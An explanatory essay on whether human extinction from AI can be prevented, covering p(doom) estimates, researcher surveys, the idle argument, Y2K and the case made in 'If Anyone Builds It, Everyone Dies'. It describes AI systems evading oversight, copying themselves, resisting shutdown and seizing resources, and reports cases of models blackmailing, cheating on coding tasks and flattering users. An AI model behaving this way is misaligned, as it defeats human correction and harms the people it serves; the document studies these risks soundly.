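# Whether human extinction from AI can be prevented, and what changes public understanding of the danger

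## What is meant by extinction from AI, and who expects it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or leave humanity alive but permanently unable to decide its own future. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. For decades afterwards, the idea was discussed mostly in science fiction and by a few academics. Newspapers covered it in 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement ranking the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. It returned to the news more prominently in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with a public warning. The two main questions here are whether anyone can prevent the outcome, and whether the public's understanding of the danger affects whether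 anyone does.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many of the estimates use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a less capable system, about as good as people at most intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have lost control over humanity's future and cannot get it back. "Existential catastrophe" includes both, but not a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild.

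### The routes to catastrophe

Experts mostly worry about people using very powerful AI as a weapon or losing control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Some researchers also describe a slower route to extinction that involves no attack.

In misuse, an AI system causes harm by doing what its user wants, so aligning it with the user's wishes is no protection. For example, a person or group could ask for help with a biological weapon, or with an attack on power and water systems, and get expertise they lacked. Extinction would be hard to cause this way, because a pathogen would have to reach isolated populations too, and few groups want everyone dead, themselves included. Disempowerment is easier to picture, since a small group could use AI to seize power and then keep it without needing soldiers or officials who might one day refuse an order.

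Loss of control starts with a capable system whose goals differ from what its developers intended. People might switch such a system off or retrain it, so it has a reason to evade oversight, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. Many researchers expect the danger to grow with recursive self-improvement, when AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this might be close, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported. To explain why loss of control would end in death, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that human beings consist of useful resources, including "conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more nearby. A system pursuing some large goal could take all of these resources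 without hating people.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a milder scenario in which "self-sovereign" AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, in an essay covered by Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Humans could survive alongside these agents, at least for a time. People disagree about how near any of this is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios noted, rated today's systems as incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that there was now "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as reported in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

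The slow route is called gradual disempowerment, after a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills those roles better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less and be under less pressure to serve human interests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the central idea, that several societal systems could each be "individually moving away from human influence and control". This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. People would lose power first, and would go extinct only if they later lost the means to feed and protect themselves.

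### What a p(doom) refers to

People who discuss these outcomes often give them a probability, called p(doom) for "probability of doom". The term started as slang among bloggers and AI researchers and spread in 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the numbers are hard to compare because people define doom differently and make different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond. Many also don't say what time period their estimate covers.

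Suppose Ann and Ben both put the risk from AI at 10%. Ann means the chance that AI will kill every human by 2036. Ben means the chance that humanity will eventually die out or permanently lose control if anyone builds superintelligence. If Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2036, and that half of the possible catastrophes would kill everyone, then his probability of extinction by 2036 is at most 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is a quarter of Ann's. The period alone can make a larger difference, since a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, while over a century it is about 0.1% a year.

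Real estimates from a single person can show the same spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46%, which is the probability he gave in a 2023 post that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance that most humans die in that window at about 20%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 5–50% in October 2026, depending on the definition of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists him at 50%. In June 2024, Hinton gave more than 50% as his personal impression and 10–20% after allowing for the views of people who disagree.

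Details also get lost in retelling. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but a few lines later restated it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, rather than by 2036.

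A p(doom) can also be ambiguous about prevention. It may be the probability of catastrophe given what the forecaster expects people to do to prevent it, or the probability if they do nothing. A forecaster who says 10% may think the risk would be 60% without a large effort to reduce it, and expect people to make that effort. It would then be a mistake to cite the 10% as a reason not to make the effort, since the forecaster arrived at 10% by assuming it.

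### Individual estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, are at the high end of the range. Their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limits the claim in its title to superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding. It gives no probability that anyone will build it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, without a date or condition, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%, a figure from 2023. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.9% and, according to Axios, 99.99%.

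The best-known middle estimates cluster between 10% and 25%, but they are for different outcomes. Hubinger, who rated the risk from existing models as low, gave a figure for the death of all humans within ten years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that, like the earlier one, does not mention extinction.

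Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, put the probability at 20% in July 2023. He based this partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and then a greater than 50% chance that AI itself, or humans using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale, so his estimate includes misuse. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, said in October 2026 that the probability was 50% if someone creates superintelligence.

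Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now runs AMI Labs, is the most prominent scientist at the low end of the estimates. In April 2024 he put the chance of extinction from AI below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are often grouped with LeCun, but they have refused to give a number. They argued in 2024 that a probability needs support from a record of similar past events or from a tested theory, and that extinction by AI has neither. They think the subjective judgment that remains is too unreliable to guide policy.

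Several people on the other side partly agree. Hinton told CNN that anyone offering such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) described the practice as making up a number because the real considerations are hard to keep in one's head.

The usual defence of these estimates is that nobody can avoid guessing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of researchers says that a government deciding whether to hurry a technology along or regulate it is already betting on some view of the harms. Stating the guess makes it easier to examine. Small probabilities also matter because the stakes are so high. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, referring strictly to extinction, calculates that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about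 extinction risk from AI?*). The arithmetic is right for a world of over eight billion people, but it assumes that someone could tell whether a given project had moved the risk by 0.1%. People whose own estimates range from 10% to above 50% cannot do that. The estimates are better as evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously than as measurements of it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

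Famous people are a poor sample, since those with striking views get asked more often. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the survey that journalists have cited most. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. A random group of 1,321 estimated the probability that progress in AI would lead to human extinction, or to an equally lasting and severe "disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both figures alongside its own. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

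Other respondents got variants of the question, and the wording affected their answers. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%. Asking only about catastrophes due to human inability to control AI doubled it to 10%, even though these are a subset of the catastrophes in the first question and so cannot be more likely. Separate groups answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent.

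Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were asked from the "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it does less to address the complaint about framing. It also means that many of the answers behind the 5% median came from people who had hardly considered the matter.

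A team at University College London avoided the framing problem by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. Karanam sees this as a corrective to talk of extinction. But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still answer "misinformation", so the two surveys do not conflict. AI Impacts puts the response rate of the University College London survey at 4%, compared with 15% for its own.

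Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. When *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the 2023 question to people arriving at a talk at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the adapted question contained a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded". Language models' answers are closer to the researchers'. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that figure for 241 models given the 2023 question. Models learn from human writing, including coverage of these surveys, so their answer is hardly an independent opinion.

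Researchers may hold firmer views on policy than on how likely extinction is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, though someone can favour this without expecting extinction.

The best source for recent probabilities is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). Respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe smaller than extinction, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave separate answers for a world where AI progress by 2030 is slow, leaving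 AI as a capable assistant, and one where it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The probability of extinction must be lower than these figures, assuming it would result from deaths on that scale. The probability of disempowerment could be higher, because people can lose control of their future without dying. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The forecasters disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach the 10% threshold, and some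 expected warning events to lead to protective rules first.

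## What it would mean for the danger to be inevitable, preventable or averted

People who give the same p(doom) can still disagree about whether anyone can do anything about it. A catastrophe is inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone does. It is preventable if people could do something that would stop it or make it much less likely, even if nobody does and the catastrophe happens. People have averted it if it did not happen but would have without their efforts.

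Whether the danger can be prevented also depends on who is trying to prevent it. No private citizen can stop a war between two countries, though the two governments could. Similarly, the United States and China acting together have options for controlling AI that neither has alone, and a single employee of an AI company has far fewer. Some people who call the danger inevitable mean only that they personally can't stop it.

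### Four claims that sound alike

The strongest claim is that AI will cause extinction whatever anyone does. Hardly anyone says exactly this. Yudkowsky came close in a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In the last few words he predicts that people won't make much effort, which is different from saying that no effort could work.

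*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's later book with Soares, claims only that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes the book's statement that "the situation is not hopeless", because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and "its creation can still be prevented". In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All*, the podcast host Jon Bateman introduced the argument with the same exception, that AI has put humanity on a path to extinction "unless we can get together as an international community" and agree to a freeze.

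A person can be very sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built and still be fairly hopeful. Suppose Carla is 95% sure of this, but expects a treaty to hold and puts the chance that anyone builds superintelligence at 20%. Her probability of extinction by this route is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. Dev thinks superintelligence would have a 30% chance of killing everyone, but is certain that someone will build it. Dev's probability is therefore 30%, which is higher than Carla's, although Carla sounds much more alarmed.

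Others say catastrophe is likely on the present course. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years "absent a course correction". He writes that extinction is "not guaranteed" but could be "more likely than not", and he wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. If governments imposed the ban and everyone lived, that would not prove his forecast wrong, because it describes what happens without a ban.

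The weakest claim is that extinction from AI is possible. Even LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% allows for that. Someone who says that AI "could" or "might" cause extinction is claiming only this, unless they also give a probability. Many arguments go wrong by switching from one claim to another. Evidence that a catastrophe is possible doesn't show that it is likely, and a good objection to inevitability doesn't show that the risk is small.

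### The idle argument

Treating a prediction as a reason not to act is an old mistake. Greek philosophers called it the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero, in *de Fato* (44 BC), gives the example of a sick man who is fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is fated will happen whether or not he sees a doctor so, according to the argument, he has no reason to see one.

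Cicero points out that the same argument works without mentioning fate. Either AI will kill everyone or it won't. If it will, trying to prevent it is a waste of time, and if it won't, nobody needs to try.

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He replied that some events are "confatal", meaning they are fated together with whatever brings them about. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with his wife. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover by seeing a doctor.

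It is a mistake to compare acting with not acting while treating the outcome as fixed, unless the outcome doesn't depend on the action. Suppose a large effort would cut the risk of catastrophe from AI from 60% to 10%, and would never cause a catastrophe itself. Out of 100 possible futures in which people make the effort, 90 end well, and 50 of those would have ended in catastrophe without it. The fact that AI either kills everyone or doesn't in each future is no reason to think the effort was pointless.

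Carneades, a later philosopher, objected to Chrysippus that if earlier causes fix everything, they also fix whether the patient calls the doctor, so nothing is really in anyone's power. This is a serious problem for the Stoic account of free will, but it doesn't make the idle argument sound, because patients who see a good doctor still recover more often.

Some events will happen whatever anyone does, such as the impact of an asteroid too large and too close to deflect. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does, but O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a poor choice because the day of Socrates' death depends on what he does. To show that extinction from AI is inevitable in this sense, someone would have to show that every available action would fail, including all the major governments agreeing to stop. Showing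 that governments are unlikely to agree is not enough.

A person can accept all this and still say, "The governments won't agree, and nothing I do will change that." This differs from the idle argument, because the outcome may hardly depend on one person's efforts. But governments and companies are made up of people, and if enough of them reason this way, the prediction that nobody will act comes true.

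### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is self-defeating if people's response to it makes it false, and self-fulfilling if their response makes it true. The Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) gave people reason to worry about both. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (February 1999), a US Senate committee called this a "worldwide collective crisis". If such warnings persuaded organisations to repair their computers, the crisis would not happen and the warnings would look foolish.

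Fear of Y2K could also do damage. Australia's Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. If firms and households all expected a downturn, they might cause one by cutting their spending. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), praised Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, for reassurances that discouraged people from stockpiling goods and pulling money out of American markets.

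These reactions make it hard to publish an accurate forecast. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 60% if nobody is worried, and for every ten percentage points in the published forecast, people do enough work to cut the risk by five points. A forecast of 60% would be too high, because the risk would fall to 30%, and a forecast of 30% would be too low, because the risk would fall only to 45%. Only a forecast of 40% stays accurate after people react to it, since 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. If very high forecasts made people give up, a forecast of near-certain disaster could also turn out accurate.

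Predictions about AI can make what they predict more or less likely. A government that believes a warning may restrict development, while a company that believes superintelligence is coming regardless may try to build it first, which makes its arrival more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. If the world heeds them and nobody ever builds it, that claim will never be tested.

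### Why one success is not enough

Preventing a catastrophe this year doesn't prevent one next year. The probability of catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before, is the hazard rate. The chance of surviving several periods is the chance of surviving the first, times the chance of surviving the second, and so on. With hazard rates h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ:

chance of survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

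If the hazard rate is 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving ten decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the rate starts at 10% and halves every decade, most of the danger comes early.

| Decades survived | Chance if the rate stays at 10% | Chance if it halves each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% |
| 5 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 12% | 81% |

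In the last column, the chance of survival never falls below about 81%. This requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough that the sum of the rates over all decades is finite. If the rate in the nth decade is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the sum grows without limit. The chance of survival then falls slowly towards zero, and is below 50% after a thousand decades.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". *What is existential security* quotes from his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he calculates that a constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 90%. The risk could stop falling once it was low enough, since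 the universe won't support life for ever. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord divides the work into getting through the immediate danger and building safeguards that last. He thinks the second part may be easier than it sounds, because good institutions and a better understanding of risk can help in every later century. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent. But risks can also grow. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the danger from climate change was decreasing while the danger of nuclear war had grown after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

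The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the total risk will fall very far. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think existential risk is high now have less reason than they suppose to call reducing it astronomically valuable. If every century has the same value and carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected future is worth only four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk adds only one more, because humanity would face the same danger in the next century.

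Prevention is worth far more if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the action is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the action is worth a tenth of a century. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway.

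Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are weak. If new technology makes the present dangerous, later, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says Ord doesn't explain how this would reduce the risk by as much as the argument needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people worried about extinction blame technology. Countries also have an incentive to leave the spending to other countries.

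The researcher Carl Shulman is more optimistic. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes his view that the rate of catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because cheap detection and sterilisation would protect people from biological threats. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving a billion years.

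Thorstad's paper also sets aside an important argument, that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. If that is right, an aligned superintelligence could cause the drop in risk that Thorstad doubts, while a misaligned one could end humanity first. His criticism does show that surviving the arrival of superintelligence isn't enough for existential security, because something also has to keep later risk low. But it gives people alive today little reason to stop trying to prevent extinction, since even in his bleakest model, doing so this century is worth up to a century of human life.

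### How anyone could tell that they had averted it

On 1 January 2000, computers around the world mostly kept working. The Senate committee gave its final report the subtitle "Crisis Averted" and judged that the estimated $100 billion spent in the United States was justified. But the committee was surprised by how few problems other countries had, and said the full extent of Y2K failures would probably never be known, because organisations had no incentive to report them. It also noted that experts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. By late 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%.

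The Australian economist John Quiggin, who was publicly sceptical about Y2K before 2000, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent preparing for it was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small businesses did almost nothing, yet Italy and these businesses had few problems. Quiggin thought most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. He also pointed out that anyone who recommended expensive repairs was safe from blame, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

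Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, defended the effort in *What Really Happened in Y2K* (2017). In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Engineers found thousands of other faults before the date, but some that they missed did harm. One made a hospital computer system miscalculate women's ages, so more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

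Thomas also answers the point about Italy. Countries that started late used tools and corrected software that others had already paid for. One set of estimates for 1999 puts Italy's own spending at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. But Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell equipment and others to get organisations to act.

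The evidence supports part of each account. Tests such as the Swedish one show that repairs prevented particular failures, and the quiet start to 2000 in less prepared places counts against the predictions of general collapse. Neither shows how much of the spending was necessary. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* notes that the Senate report avoided looking deeply into that question. Quiggin, writing 25 years after the event in his essay *Y2K*, says that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that the dispute will never be resolved.

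It would be harder to tell with AI than with Y2K whether precautions had averted a disaster. Y2K had a fixed date, engineers could move a clock forward to see what would break, and researchers could compare countries that had made different amounts of effort. Nobody knows when superintelligence might arrive. Developers can test weaker systems, but Soares points out that a failed test on a system that can't escape is very different from a failure in one that can. And because an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill people everywhere, researchers couldn't compare countries that took precautions with countries that didn't.

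People would learn about the danger slowly if they only waited to see whether a catastrophe happened. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 1% per decade. After a decade without one, their confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to about 52%, and after a century to only about 72%. They would get better evidence by looking at what causes the risk, such as whether anyone has the chips and methods to build superintelligence, or whether developers can reliably control what it would do. Inspectors might be able to confirm that nobody was building superintelligence this year, but they would have to check again next year.

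## The argument that superintelligence, once built, would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they wrote for the general public as part of a campaign for an international ban. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes much the same case more briefly in *The Problem*, a separate statement from February 2025. The argument has five premises:

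1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and don't design them in detail.
2. Training gives developers too little control over what a system ends up wanting.
3. Nearly all the goals that a superintelligence might have conflict with human survival.
4. A superintelligence would win the conflict.
5. The first failure would kill everyone, so nobody would get a second attempt.

"Wanting" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and punishes mistakes, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that it wants to win. MIRI expects AI systems to behave more like this as they improve, because a system can't finish a long, difficult project unless it keeps finding ways round obstacles. Companies are trying to build systems that can finish such projects.

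### Grown rather than designed

To make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, engineers start with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model predicts the next word, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words the model works well, but nobody wrote the rules it follows or can read them from the weights. Kraus repeats the book's comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

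Hardly anyone disputes this premise, but critics doubt that it makes AI uncontrollable. Neural networks tolerate changes better than most machines, including rockets. *IABIED Book Review*, which sets the book's arguments beside those of its critics, mentions that researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a model without doing much harm. They can also strengthen or weaken a tendency by adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity. Interpretability researchers are also gradually working out what happens inside trained models.

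MIRI replies that interpretability is nowhere near good enough. It quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, saying in 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from progress in the field that the danger was under control. MIRI also doubts that a network contains any separate "badness" to find and remove, since the abilities that help a system finish a hard job would also help it evade its overseers. If developers keep rejecting models whose thoughts look dangerous, they may end up with models whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect.

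### Whether developers get what they train for

In 2022, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun. They always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved it, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward during training, so training didn't favor one over the other. *IABIED Book Review* gives this as a real example of a system learning a different goal from the intended one. The remedy it gives is to put the coin in random places during training.

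Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have too many hidden ambiguities of this kind for anyone to remove. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex. Once people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, they could have the pleasure without the calories or the children.

The book applies this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to delight its users. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes possible results. In the simplest, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat. If Mink prefers artificial conversation partners, it kills everyone and talks to those instead. If its preferences differ slightly in another way, it spends eternity receiving strings of gibberish that trigger whatever mechanism it developed in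 training to detect a good chat.

Evolution may be the wrong comparison for AI training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent changes every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely agree. The difference they describe is real, though the three founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate most jobs, and so have a stake in the answer.

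Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), suggests animal breeding as a better analogy than evolution. He expects that breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction would work across the present range of human behaviour, and would perhaps fail only far beyond it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the more basic objection that researchers now have real AI systems to study, and should rely on those more than on an analogy. Similarly, most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but nobody would use that fact to estimate the casualties in Ukraine when there is direct evidence about the war itself.

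The book's defenders reply that the analogy is meant to show only that the link between training and goals is complicated, which is a weaker claim than critics suppose. The book says that if every complication were visible early and easy to fix, its claim would be that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies". The title's stronger claim, that everyone dies if anyone builds it, requires some problems to stay hidden, perhaps because they appear only after a system has reflected on its goals, modified itself or built successors. This makes the argument more reasonable but also dependent on problems that nobody has yet observed.

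Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. They are therefore not reassured that language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, are good at judging what people consider right. One essay quoted in *IABIED Book Review* infers that AI will understand human values well before it has dangerous abilities, and they don't dispute this. In the book's online supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* imagines an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She gets good at acting drunk without getting drunk, and would be worse at the job if she did. *If AIs are trained on human data* concedes that human text makes human-like concerns more likely, but compares the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare.

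The example of the actress shows that a system could imitate kindness without being kind, but not that this is the usual result when developers reward kind behaviour over millions of examples. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would threaten extinction, including two of Yudkowsky's, and rejects all of them. However, companies now train AI with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, such as working code, regardless of how it gets them, so the model can learn methods that no human would have used.

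Alexander asked Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't absorb ethical rules as most children do. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky answered that many things would go wrong at once, and that if one or even three of them went right, as they do in children, "this will not be enough to save us".

Part of this confidence comes from the argument that far more possible goals would be bad for people than good, so a goal picked at random would almost certainly be bad. Critics reply that a similar count would prove that neural networks can't learn. Of the possible networks that fit a given set of training data, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet training regularly produces ones that succeed. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the danger depends on which goals training tends to produce, and counting possible goals doesn't show which those are. Still, a system can perform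 skilfully in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, as CoinRun showed.

Evidence from recent models supports a moderate version of the premise. The book's supplement lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT flattering its users after an update and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares consider these signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the drives look more human than alien. They add that most conversations with chatbots go well. They are right that the list doesn't show alien goals, but a superintelligence willing to blackmail people would be dangerous even if its motives were human.

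A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and others is more informative because the researchers controlled the training. They trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it also began to say, in unrelated conversations, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers hadn't intended this change in its general character. The result is strong evidence that control over a model's goals is imprecise, but much weaker evidence for the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones.

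### Why the wrong goals would be fatal

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a system would work out what is good and then do it, as some people hope. *Counting Arguments and AI*, a critique by segyges of the case for doom, accepts the basic thesis as roughly correct. But the thesis only establishes that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible.

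The argument for danger then depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to do certain things. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. Anyone who tries to switch it off or give it a new goal is also an obstacle, because the ball might then not reach the top. More resources and more control over its surroundings would help it achieve this goal and nearly any other.

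MIRI argues that a powerful system with such goals, besides taking the resources people need to live, might get rid of humans because they could build a rival superintelligence with different goals. It might also kill people as a side effect, if its factories multiplied so fast that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

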